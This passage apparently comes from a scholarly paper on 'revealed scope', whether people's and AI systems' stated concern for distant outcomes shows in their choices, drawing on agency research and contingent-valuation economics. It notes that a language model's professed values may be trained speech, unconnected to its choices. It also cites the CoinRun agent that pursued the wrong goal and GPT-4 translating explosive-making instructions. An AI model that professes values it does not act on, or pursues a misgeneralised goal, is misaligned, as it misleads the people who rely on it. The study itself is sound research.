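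Schwitzgebel's work on belief suggests a reason to doubt that this makes her goal scope infinite on the first day. Some dispositions change instantly. When he hears that his department has a new chair, he immediately expects to take his questions to a different office. But attitudes that reflect a person's values change slowly and with effort, and a sincere judgment may be only the beginning. When Doctor and colleagues say that the person's life goes on much as before, they are describing someone whose dispositions mostly haven't changed yet.

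Their comparison of different vows also counts against an immediate change. They consider a person who swears to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. His vow is as universal in wording as the Bodhisattva's, but they judge his scope narrow because personal desires are limited and much the same in everyone. They also rank Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, below the Bodhisattva. He wants to prevent every being everywhere from awakening, but keeping things as they are involves far less measuring and changing of the world. In both cases they judge scope by what the agent would have to do rather than by the universal wording. By that method, a new Bodhisattva's scope should depend on what she is now ready to do.

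Earlier in the paper, they also write that an agent's goals cease to exist if its care cone shrinks to a point or extends over every possible state. By that account, a vow that made the cone truly infinite would leave the person with no goals. They may mean that she cares about every being, which is less than caring about every state of the world. The claim about infinity depends on which one they mean, but the diagram of the two cones doesn't distinguish them.

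The vow can still change what a person does as well as what they say. Suppose that Maya, a nurse, takes it on a Saturday. On Monday, because of the vow, she gets up half an hour early to meditate and stays patient with a man on the ward who insults her. But these choices may not depend on whether there are beings in other galaxies. If an astronomer had convinced her on Sunday night that there is no life beyond Earth, she would probably have acted the same way. Her choices show that she is concerned for her patients and for the kind of person she will be in some years' time. Suppose she later gives up part of her savings for a project that can only benefit people centuries from now, and would not have done so had she thought that nobody would be alive then. Her choices will then have begun to respond to something much further away.

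The vow therefore widens Maya's stated scope as soon as she speaks, while her goal scope widens as her dispositions change. She may be ready to choose differently before she faces an actual choice, but an observer will usually learn of this only when she chooses. No series of choices could show that her goal scope had become infinite, because in every situation they are likely to meet, someone who cares about all beings within a million light years would act the same as someone who cares about all beings everywhere.

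Doctor and colleagues could reply that they meant the care cone to record what a person has committed herself to, whatever her habits are. That is coherent, but it fits badly with their proposal to compare very different beings, including artificial ones, by their radius of compassion, and to create only beings with a large one. If taking a vow were enough for an infinite radius, a machine might qualify by producing a sentence that states the vow.

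### What a model's statement of concern can be

A language model can already write "I care about the people of the year 3000", and there are at least three possible explanations for why it would.

A model's statements that it cares about future people may be reports of its other dispositions. To be reports, they have to depend on those dispositions as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. If developers retrained the model to ignore future people in its choices, without training it on any sentences about itself, a model that reported accurately would stop saying it cares about them.

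The model's words may also be a manner of speaking that it learned in post-training and would use regardless of what it chose. Colin's words are similarly independent of his preferences, but he is hiding a preference, while a model that learned to speak this way need not be hiding anything.

A model may also say that it cares about distant outcomes, or that it doesn't, because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt. If it is given the first page of a miser's diary, it may well write that he doesn't care about anyone born after his death, and it may write the opposite if the diary is a saint's. Neither statement is evidence of what the model itself would choose.

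A model's statement that it cares about distant outcomes can be both trained and accurate, just as a child taught to say sorry may also be sorry. The wording doesn't show whether the statement is accurate. Researchers can change the prompt and check whether the model still says it cares. If it does, they still have to compare the statement with the model's choices to tell whether it reports a real concern or is only a habit of speech.

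A model's statement can also act as a commitment, within limits. Because the model continues from its own earlier sentences, professing concern early in a conversation may affect which option it picks later. Maya can gradually change through practice, whereas the model's network does not change during a conversation. What it professed can affect the next conversation only if someone supplies the text again or uses it in further training.

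## Acting for its sake

A rough test of revealed scope is to ask whether Ruth would have chosen differently if she had expected humanity to end in 2900. This removes a distant outcome and leaves the rest of her life unchanged. Turning the test into a measurement requires specifying the action, what she gives up to take it, the size of the distant effect, and the choice to compare hers with.

### The definition

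Offer an agent an action that has a cost now and an effect at distance *d*, in years or in kilometres. Let

*s*(*d*) = P(acts | the effect is real) − P(acts | the agent knows that the effect is absent)

where P is a probability and everything nearer than *d* is the same in both cases. The agent's revealed scope is the set of distances at which *s*(*d*) is above zero by more than sampling error can explain. It holds only for a stated cost and a stated stake, which is the size of the distant effect.

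A person can pay for a distant benefit without being motivated by it. Someone who gives ten euros to a fund for the thirty-first century may only have wanted to please the friend who was collecting. Samuelson compared the basket a shopper bought with others she could have afforded. To tell whether someone acted for the sake of a distant effect, an observer also needs to know what she would have done if her action had not had that effect, and usually only an experiment can show this.

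Holding an action's nearer effects constant takes some care, because most distant effects come with nearer ones. A newly planted oak gives shade in 40 years as well as in 200. To test whether the later shade matters to people planting oaks, an experimenter could tell one of two groups that a road will replace the trees after 199 years. Both groups would then expect the same shade for the first 199 years.

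Revealed scope is a set of distances because it can have gaps, which a single outer limit would not show. An emigrant may send money to her home village 8,000 kilometres away but ignore an appeal from a town 200 kilometres away.

The definition is also stricter than a similar one by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who use "temporal scope" for the interval over which an agent weighs results according to its preference. If an agent gives a distant harm some weight in every decision but never enough to change one, the harm is inside the agent's temporal scope but outside its revealed scope.

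### Systems that would act differently

The idea behind the formula is close to a definition of agency from computer science. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) defined an agent as any system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects on the world. In their examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so its effect on the water is an accident.

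Their simplest example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures reverse. A mouse that has learned of the change over repeated trials will start heading left.

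The mouse would also change direction if the ice made it slip most of the time. But if the experimenter arranged for the mouse to find cheese equally often on either side, it would stop adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. They use the same test to find what any agent values for its own sake. They cut off a variable's further effects and check whether the agent still responds to the variable.

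*Discovering Agents* suggests using this kind of adaptation as a “test for goal-directed influence”, to distinguish it from incidental influence. The quantity *s*(*d*) applies the test to one change, the removal of an effect at distance *d*. The paper's proofs assume that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch without a reason, so a single switch is enough to show that something matters to them. People are less consistent, and the same person may pay on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, so *s*(*d*) is a difference between probabilities and needs a margin of error.

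Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, commented under a post about it by zac_kenton that such work is valuable mainly for clarifying concepts, and that practical algorithms are almost incidental. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats precise, measurable definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as work that mathematicians still have to do. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Revealed scope is narrower than goal-directedness, since it concerns one action and one effect at a time.

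### Removing an effect or guaranteeing it

An experimenter can make an action irrelevant to an outcome in two ways, by ensuring that the outcome won't happen whatever the agent does or that it will happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on the second. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

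Either method can supply the comparison for *s*(*d*) if the agent believes what it is told. Suppose only a quarter of a group believes its money will help anyone in a thousand years, and the others behave as if it won't. A true effect of 20 points among the believers will then appear as 5 points in the whole group, a result that reflects disbelief as much as indifference. Kenton and colleagues likewise distinguish changes that an agent learns about before it settles on a policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge, because it can adapt only to the first kind.

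The message can also change more than the experimenter intended. When Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version of their definition on the language model GPT-4, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the danger of the request more obvious. This is far more likely than the naive reading, which is that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach him and stopped because he had no need to learn. An experimenter who tells people that their money will do no good in the year 3000 has to make sure that the message doesn't also suggest, for example, that the charity is badly run.

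### An invented example

In this invented example, a town asks 800 people, randomly split into four groups of 200, for $10 each towards a seal on an old waste pit. It tells three of the groups that without the seal the pit will leak and spoil one village's well for a year. The town dates the leak 10 years from now for the first group, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. It tells the fourth group that geologists have shown that the pit can't leak, so the seal will help nobody, but that the town will fit it anyway. The letters, collectors and thank-you cards are otherwise the same for all four groups.

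| When the seal helps | People who pay, out of 200 | Share | *s*(*d*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 20% | | |
| In 10 years | 120 | 60% | 40 points | 4.5 points |
| In 100 years | 70 | 35% | 15 points | 4.4 points |
| In 1,000 years | 42 | 21% | 1 point | 4.0 points |

The standard error shows how much *s*(*d*) would typically vary by chance if the town repeated the experiment with new people. With *n* people in each group, it is

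√[*p*<sub>*d*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*d*</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*]

where *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the share who pay when the benefit is at distance *d*, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share who pay when there is none. A range of about two standard errors on each side gives 31 to 49 points at 10 years, 6 to 24 at 100 years, and −7 to 9 at 1,000 years. At a cost of $10 and a stake of one village's water for a year, the group's revealed scope therefore includes 10 and 100 years. The experiment provides no evidence that it includes 1,000.

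Suppose 90% of the same people say they care about the people of the year 3000. About a fifth paid for the seal with the distant benefit, but almost as many in the fourth group paid for a seal that helps nobody. The distant benefit therefore accounts for about 1 percentage point, and even the top of the range, 9 points, is only a tenth of the share who say they care. Without the fourth group, an observer might conclude that about a fifth act on this concern.

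None of this shows that the 90% were lying. Some may be like Dana, who wishes distant people well but hasn't thought of paying, and others might have paid $1. Sampling noise could also hide a real effect of 1 point, since each group would need about 13,000 people for a difference that small to equal two standard errors.

The result is for the group as a whole, so it doesn't show how the benefit affects each person. A difference of 15 points could mean that the benefit persuades 15% of people to pay, or that it persuades 20% and puts off another 5%, who would have given to a pleasant collector but find an appeal about the next century absurd. Asking the same person under both conditions would help to distinguish these cases, but she would then see what the experimenter was comparing and might try to look consistent.

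### Paying for no effect

Forty people paid $10 for a useless seal, so they must have had a reason other than its effect. They may have liked the collector, wanted the thank-you card, or enjoyed thinking of themselves as generous. These are near-term proxies, meaning immediate rewards that come with an action whose main effects are supposed to be distant. Money can also be a proxy, as when an owner maintains a house for its resale price. A proxy is available whether or not the distant effect is real, so it raises both terms in the formula and the subtraction removes it.

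*An experimental test of warm glow giving* (Crumpler and Grossman, 2008) reports a real experiment in which more than 20 per cent of people donated even though their gift could not benefit the charity. The experimenters told students at an American university that the charity of their choice would get $10. They then gave each student another $10 to keep or donate, and reduced the experimenters' contribution by a dollar for every dollar the student donated, so the charity would get “neither more nor less than $10”. In the last of six sessions, both sums were $15.

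Economists describe a donor's satisfaction with a function *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where *x* is what she keeps, *G* is the total that the charity receives, and *g* is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about *G* but not about who pays it. Crumpler and Grossman held *G* constant, so a pure altruist had no reason to give, but someone who values *g* itself still did. The economist James Andreoni named this motive "warm glow". Of the 102 students who showed they had understood the rules, 57% gave something. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was about a fifth of the money. Earlier studies in which gifts did benefit a charity had found averages of 30 to 50%. Warm glow could therefore account for a large part of ordinary giving in the laboratory, though the students and rules were not the same.

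Some students may have given for other reasons. Every dollar they gave saved the experimenters a dollar, and some may have thought that the experimenters wanted them to give. A later study, *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011), therefore combined Crumpler and Grossman's design with a condition in which the same people could give money directly to the experimenters. Misunderstanding was also a problem, as more than a quarter of the students gave the wrong answer when asked what the charity would receive. Someone who misunderstands such an experiment can err only by giving. Among the students who understood, 77% gave in the first two sessions and 51% in the later ones, which included a short quiz before the decision. In an experiment on revealed scope, people who don't realize that there is no effect would pay as if there were one, making *s*(*d*) too small.

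Warm glow can also depend on the distant effect. Someone may enjoy giving only because she believes the gift will do some good in a hundred years. If she learned that it would do none, the pleasure would go too, and she would stop giving. Her choice responds to the distant effect, but partly through a feeling she has today. This case is hard to classify because the pleasure may be what caring about the effect feels like. An experimenter can keep praise and thank-you cards constant but has no direct way to keep a donor's pleasure constant.

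### No sharp edge

Even a consistent person has no single revealed scope. Suppose she values a dollar's worth of benefit to a stranger as much as a dollar of her own, but discounts future benefits by 2% a year. She will pay a cost *c* for a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years if *B*/1.02<sup>*t*</sup> is greater than *c*. To pay $10 now, she would need to expect a benefit worth more than about $72 if it arrives in 100 years, or about $4 billion if it arrives in 1,000 years.

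Solving for *t* gives the greatest delay at which she will pay:

*t* = ln(*B*/*c*) / ln(1.02)

If acting costs her $10, her limit is about 233 years for a benefit worth $1,000, 581 years for one worth $1 million, and 930 years for one worth $1 billion. Every tenfold increase in the benefit adds about 116 years. Two experimenters could therefore correctly report scopes that differ by centuries if one tested her with a small benefit and the other with a huge one.

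The form of her discounting also matters. The curve that psychologists fit to answers about weeks and months, *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), flattens as the delay grows. With the human value of about 0.013 for *k*, $1 now balances about $476 in 100 years, so a person who followed this curve would look far less patient than the woman with the 2% rate. At 1,000 years the order reverses, because $1 now balances only about $4,750 on the curve, compared with $400 million at the 2% rate. These figures extend a formula for a person's own money over a few months to strangers 100 or 1,000 years from now, so they shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But they show that someone's choices over short delays reveal little about how they treat long ones.

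In a group, people's discount rates, incomes and trust in the project vary, so *s*(*d*) falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at one point. The distance at which it becomes indistinguishable from zero depends partly on sample size. With 200 people in each group, the town could hardly detect an effect below 8 points. A study of 13,000 might measure a scope centuries longer in the same population, even if no one in it had changed. Reporting *s*(*d*) at several distances, with the cost and stake, is more informative than giving one number of years.

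### An oak and a driver

An oak that sheds acorns this autumn feeds jays and squirrels. The trees that grow from some of the acorns will feed other jays in three hundred years. Its causal reach is therefore long, but the oak would shed just as many acorns if someone were going to collect and burn them all. It can't detect that the distant effect would be missing, so *s*(*d*) is zero at three hundred years.

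Ancestral oaks whose acorns grew into trees left more descendants, so an objector might say that oaks produce acorns because of what acorns lead to. Kenton and colleagues faced the same issue with thermostats. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. The process that created oaks is natural selection, which has acted only on what earlier acorns led to, so an oak and natural selection together don't respond to the jays of the twenty-fourth century either.

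The carbon dioxide from Ruth's car, unlike the acorns, comes from an agent who can understand where it goes. Yet she would still drive to school if a free filter removed it all. Warming the planet is a side effect of her driving, even though she knows about it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have lit the fire even if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he had been sure to get the money without it. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

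When the distant effect is harmful, the test applies to the action that avoids it. One of Ruth's colleagues pays $10 a day for the train because of the climate, and would drive if the filter existed. The colleague's choice depends on the exhaust, so her revealed scope extends to whatever dates she has in mind. Ruth may describe her concern in the same words, but her choice does not depend on the exhaust.

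### Planting trees for praise

Tomas plants oaks on the common only because his neighbours admire him for it. If he privately learned that a disease would kill the trees in eighty years, he would keep planting as long as his neighbours still admired him. So *s*(*d*) is zero at a hundred years.

A careless experiment could easily give the wrong result. If the experimenter announced the disease in the village newspaper, the neighbours would lose interest and Tomas would stop planting, so his behaviour would seem to depend on the fate of the oaks a century from now. The experiment rules out this conclusion only if everything nearer in time stays the same. Kenton and colleagues describe a related error. If a researcher's model omits what an agent values, their method will mistake the causes of that thing for what the agent values. A model of Tomas that included healthy trees but omitted praise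 would make it look as if he valued the trees.

Mixed motives are harder, and they can make *s*(*d*) misleading in both directions. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that none of these reasons would be enough alone. Suppose that the people she helps will live a century from now, that the three benefits are worth $5, $4 and $3 to her, and that the gift costs $10. The total is $12, so she gives. If the gift helped nobody, the total would be only $7 and she would keep her money, so her choice depends on people a century away. But if nobody were going to hear about the gift, she would keep her money whether or not it helped them, and *s*(*d*) would be zero. Her concern for those people is the same in both situations, but only in the first do the nearer rewards bring her close enough to giving for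 that concern to change her choice.

The opposite problem arises when either motive would be enough. Tomas's neighbour Greta also plants oaks, and the praise and the future shade are each worth $15 to her. If planting costs her $10 in time and saplings, she will plant for the praise even if the shade never comes, so *s*(*d*) is zero although she cares about the shade a good deal. If the cost rises to $20, praise alone is too little, but praise and shade together are worth $30. She then plants only if the shade will come, and *s*(*d*) is no longer zero. At $40 she doesn't plant in either case, and *s*(*d*) is zero again.

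Ward and colleagues' refined definition identifies Greta's motives even at a cost of $10. Under this definition, an agent intends the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make another action just as good. Staying at home would be as good for Greta only if she were certain of both praise and shade, so she intends both. A comparison that removes one outcome at a time misses this. Like Greta, some of the forty people who paid for the useless seal may have had two motives, and cared about the village as well as the thank-you card. A value of zero at one price is therefore weak evidence of indifference, and an experimenter who wants to detect concern should try several prices.

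### Following a rule written for posterity

In an imaginary village, the founders of a wood made a rule in 1826 that its caretaker must plant two oaks for each one felled, so that the village would have timber in 2026 and for centuries afterwards. Ines, the present caretaker, follows the rule because it is in her contract. If she learned that a reservoir would cover the wood in fifty years, she would keep planting until someone told her to stop. Her planting serves people in the twenty-third century, but her choice to plant doesn't depend on whether they benefit.

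The founders' choice did depend on the distant outcome, assuming that they would have written a different rule if they had expected the reservoir. They wrote the rule with a distant aim, and Ines follows it without sharing that aim. Another caretaker might follow the same rule because she trusts that it benefits later generations, even if she couldn't explain how. If she heard about the reservoir, she would ask the village council to change the rule. Both women would plant the same oaks every spring, and only their reactions to such news would distinguish them.

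Kenton and colleagues draw a similar line for programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. The program's policy is generally frozen after training, so it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining would then produce a different policy, so they regard the training process as the agent and, in general, not the finished program.

Ward and colleagues describe how such a program can fail to acquire the goal its trainers rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, normally at the right end. Researchers trained a program on this version and then put a coin directly in front of it. The program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did go for the coin. The trainers wanted both programs to get coins, but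 only the second program's behaviour depended on where the coin was.

Language models are less rigid than this, since they can respond to new information in the prompt without retraining. Ward and colleagues rely on this ability when they argue that ascribing intentions to GPT-4 is reasonable. An experimenter can therefore present a model with the same options, with and without a distant effect in the description, and compare its choices, much as with people. Even if the choice stays the same, the developers may have trained the model with distant outcomes in mind. Those outcomes would then belong to the developers' revealed scope, as the timber of later centuries belongs to the founders'.

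The village as a whole can also act for the sake of more distant outcomes than anyone who works for it. Ines plants for her wages and each councillor votes mainly to please the voters, but the council might still stop paying a caretaker if it learned about the reservoir. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formally treats such cases, building on an example from Kenton and colleagues in which a learning program has one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A standard analysis of each part by itself suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the program's surroundings. The paper proves that a coarser model, which treats the two parts as a single agent pursuing reward, is also accurate, and in that model the incentive appears. By the same reasoning, testing Ines and testing the village can give different values of *s*(*d*)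 for the same oaks.

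## People: what they say about the planet and the future, and what they pay

The town with the leaking waste pit was invented, but economists have compared imagined and real payments many times. They do this because governments often use surveys to find out how much citizens value things nobody sells, such as clean lakes or rescued seabirds. A survey describes a programme, such as cleaning up a lake, and asks people what they would pay for it. Economists call this method contingent valuation, and its usefulness depends on whether people would pay what they say.

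### Imagined money and real money

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Researchers measure it by asking some people what they would pay for a good and offering the same good for sale to others, or to the same people later. Results vary widely. In a 1987 field experiment with pints of strawberries, the stated amounts matched actual payments, but studies of hunting permits repeatedly found that people overstated what they would pay.

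John List and Craig Gallet pooled many such studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three on average. People overstated less for private goods, which only the buyer enjoys, than for public goods such as clean air. They also overstated less when asked what they would pay for something than when asked what they would accept to give it up.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) re-examined those data in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They found that the contrast between paying and accepting depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used different methods to obtain the imagined and real amounts. The contrast between private and public goods held in all their checks.

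Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies and kept 28, with 83 comparisons between them. Each study had to measure willingness to pay in money and use the same method for imagined and real payments. The average ratio of imagined to real payment was 2.60, but a few very large ratios, one of them above 25, pull up that average. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less, or not at all. The smallest ratio was 0.76, where people paid more than others had said they would.

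They also fitted an equation that predicts the real payment *A* from the stated payment *H*, both in dollars:

ln *A* = 0.199 + 0.498 ln *H* + 0.046 (ln *H*)<sup>2</sup>

In Murphy and colleagues' data, the median stated payment of $7.18 corresponds to a real one of $3.89, and the average stated payment of $26.55 corresponds to $10.24. The ratio of stated to real payments rises from 1.84 to 2.59, so people seem to exaggerate more when they name larger sums. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because a survey whose average happens to come out too high will have both a large stated payment and a large ratio. The size of the ratio is also uncertain. For a stated $10, the equation gives a real payment of about $4.90, a ratio of about two, but elsewhere the paper puts the ratio at $10 close to one. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on which variables the model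 includes and that no theory of hypothetical bias exists to guide the choice.

Later work has used more data without settling on one number. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* draws on 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covered 131 studies and looked for ways to reduce the bias. Auctions did little better than a conventional referendum question, contrary to what many economists believed. Methods that did help include "cheap talk" (a short script that warns people about the tendency to overstate), persuading people that their answers may affect what happens, and asking them afterwards how certain they are. Choice experiments, in which people choose between packages with different features and prices, also had less bias.

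These results fit the four residents at the public meeting. Dana has never thought of her concern as costing money, so a warning or a question about certainty might well lead her to name a smaller sum. It would have less effect on Emil, who sincerely expects to pay every month but doesn't.

### When the average hides the bias

Some recent experiments have found no significant difference between imagined and real choices on average, and some economists have concluded that real money is often unnecessary. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that this does not follow. Most modern experiments measure the effect of a change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food product, and the average payment does not show whether imagined stakes distort that effect.

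Revealed scope is an example, because *s*(*d*) is the effect of removing a distant benefit. Suppose that in a survey, 60% of people say they would pay for a seal that protects a village in 100 years, and 20% say they would pay for a useless one. With real money, 45% pay for the useful seal and 35% for the useless one. The average is 40% in both cases, so a standard test would find no hypothetical bias. But *s*(*d*) is 40 points in the survey and 10 points with real money.

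Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied a second factor as well as whether the stakes were real or imagined. The usual measure of bias is the difference in people's choices between real and imagined stakes. It often led to a different conclusion from the difference in the second factor's effect, and sometimes the two had opposite signs. An imagined choice could therefore exaggerate or understate how much people respond to the far future, even if the same number of people would pay in reality.

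*Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ* compares hypothetical choices between investments with choices that affected what participants received. Willingness to pay differed in the opposite direction from what earlier studies had predicted, and the usual explanations of hypothetical bias did not account for the difference. In this case, discounting every green statement by a fixed percentage would have made the estimate worse.

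### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to base damage claims on contingent valuation, and it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. The team has said that Exxon did not influence its choice of topics or its methods, though the company had an obvious interest in the findings.

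*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports what became the best-known test of insensitivity to quantity. In 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta and asked them to fill in a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, and households would pay for the nets through higher prices. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the nets would save each year. A random third of the shoppers read 2,000, another third read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. The shoppers returned 1,205 questionnaires.

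They offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average offer was a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

These figures leave out 29% of the answers. Some shoppers gave no number, and others wrote zero because they objected to the question, for instance because they thought oil companies should pay. The researchers also removed a few very large sums. The remaining answers still varied widely, with standard deviations of $132 to $187, and Desvousges and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least twice as many people for the observed differences to be significant in their main model. The study could not rule out that people offered modestly more to save more birds, but it would have clearly shown offers rising in proportion to the number of birds.

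The team chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the migration route through the middle of the continent where the birds were. Few of the shoppers would ever see the birds. They said they cared about these distant birds, but their stated concern hardly changed with the number of lives at stake.

### The reply from survey designers

Richard Carson, an economist who has designed many such surveys, collected the arguments in their defence in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997). He accepts that surveys can show insensitivity to quantity but argues that good ones generally avoid it.

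Carson first criticises the bird study's wording. The questionnaires also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who thought in percentages would have read about three similar, very small effects and could reasonably offer similar sums. Carson also reanalysed a version of the data without the top and bottom tenths of the answers and found that offers rose with the share of birds saved, though not at every step. He concedes that the study is evidence for insensitivity if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

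David Schkade and John Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud while answering, with an interviewer in the room. They found that the number of birds had no significant effect on how much people offered to pay. Carson points out that their test ignored the order of the three numbers, which made an increase harder to detect. In his own analysis, offers rose significantly with the number of birds, with medians of $25, $30 and $50.

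He then listed more than 30 comparisons in which separate groups answered questions about different amounts. Most of the studies had done a lot of preliminary testing. People offered to pay significantly more for preserving more acres of Canadian farmland, preventing more deaths in car accidents, or cleaning more debris off distant beaches. The list contains only studies that found an effect, so it shows that survey answers can vary with quantity, but not how often they do.

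Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods that people value without using them. Up to 2001, 49% of studies failed a test of whether people would pay more for a larger quantity of the good. From 2001 to 2016, 59% failed, although researchers had long known of the problem.

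Burrows and colleagues also measured how strongly offers respond to quantity, which Carson's tests of direction don't measure. They used an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which an offer rises when the quantity rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, multiplying the quantity by *k* multiplies the offer by *k*<sup>*e*</sup>. For ten times the quantity, people offer ten times as much if the elasticity is 1, and about 1.6 times as much if it is 0.2. In the 21 studies for which Burrows and colleagues could calculate it, the elasticity was below 0.2 in 12 and above 0.5 in only three.

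The same calculation puts the disputed experiments on one scale. The wilderness row uses another Exxon-funded study, which asked people about one wilderness area in the Rocky Mountains or about all 57. The single area made up about a tenth of their total land.

| What people valued | Increase in quantity | Increase in offer | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shoppers in malls (averages) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
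| Birds, people thinking aloud (medians) | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| Wilderness (averages) | about 10 times | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |

Critics and defenders can both cite this table, because the offers rise in every row but by far less than the quantity. A less than proportional rise need not be a mistake, since people have limited budgets and a tenth wilderness area may add less than the first. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people evidently considered what the water would do. They valued a second rise in the water level more than the first, but a third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. It is harder to find such a reason for valuing 200,000 birds at hardly more than 2,000.

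Newer surveys also show insensitivity to scope. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four sizes. In the basic analysis, the amounts offered differed significantly only between the very large spill and the small one.

Insensitivity to quantity also affects how far ahead people will act. If a benefit becomes a thousand times larger and the woman with a 2% discount rate values it a thousand times as much, her limit extends by about 349 years. With an elasticity of 0.2, she would value it only about four times as much, and her limit would extend by about 70 years. She could say that the far future matters because so many people will live in it, yet their number would add little to what she would pay.

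### One per cent of income

*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of willingness to pay for climate action. Interviewers asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Of those asked, 69% said yes, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would agree to give the 1%.

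Löschel, Sturm and Vogt (2013), in *The Demand for Climate Protection*, gave residents of the German city of Mannheim a real opportunity to buy European Union carbon allowances and have them withdrawn, so that industry could no longer use them. Power stations and factories in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total number of allowances is limited. Participants were willing to pay a mean of about €12 a tonne, but the median was zero, so at least half of them would not pay anything.

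Diederich and Goeschl (2014) used the same idea online with 2,440 Germans in *Willingness to Pay for Voluntary Climate Action and Its Determinants*. Each participant chose between a cash prize, which varied in size from person to person, and the withdrawal of an allowance for one tonne. They estimated from these choices that participants were willing to pay about €6 on average.

These results are not directly comparable with the 69%, because the two studies asked about different things. A household with an income of €3,000 a month that gave 1% would contribute €360 a year, enough for 30 tonnes at €12, while the median participant in Mannheim would not pay for one tonne. But many people who agree to contribute 1% probably imagine a programme in which others contribute too, whereas the buyer of an allowance acts alone. Some buyers may also doubt that withdrawing an allowance reduces emissions.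 The samples also differ, and no one has asked the same worldwide sample to actually pay.

Real payments can also be large. In an American study by the team that ran the global survey, people divided $450 between themselves and an organisation that offsets emissions, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the decisions. On average, they gave away about half. The money was a windfall that each person had only a small chance of receiving, so it was easier to give away than a monthly share of wages. Even so, the size of the donations suggests that concern about the climate is more than talk.

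### Four outcomes in 63 countries

*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) measured words and effort in the same people. When separate studies are compared, a difference could come from either the people or the questions. The team recruited 59,440 participants in 63 countries and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of 11 short exercises meant to encourage climate action. It then measured their belief in climate change, their support for policies against it, their willingness to share information about it on social media, and their effort, counted in trees earned.

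The tree task was deliberately tedious. Participants looked through pages of 60 numbers and marked each one that had an even first digit and an odd last digit. For every page they completed correctly, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight trees. Participants gave up time but no money, and they could stop whenever they liked.

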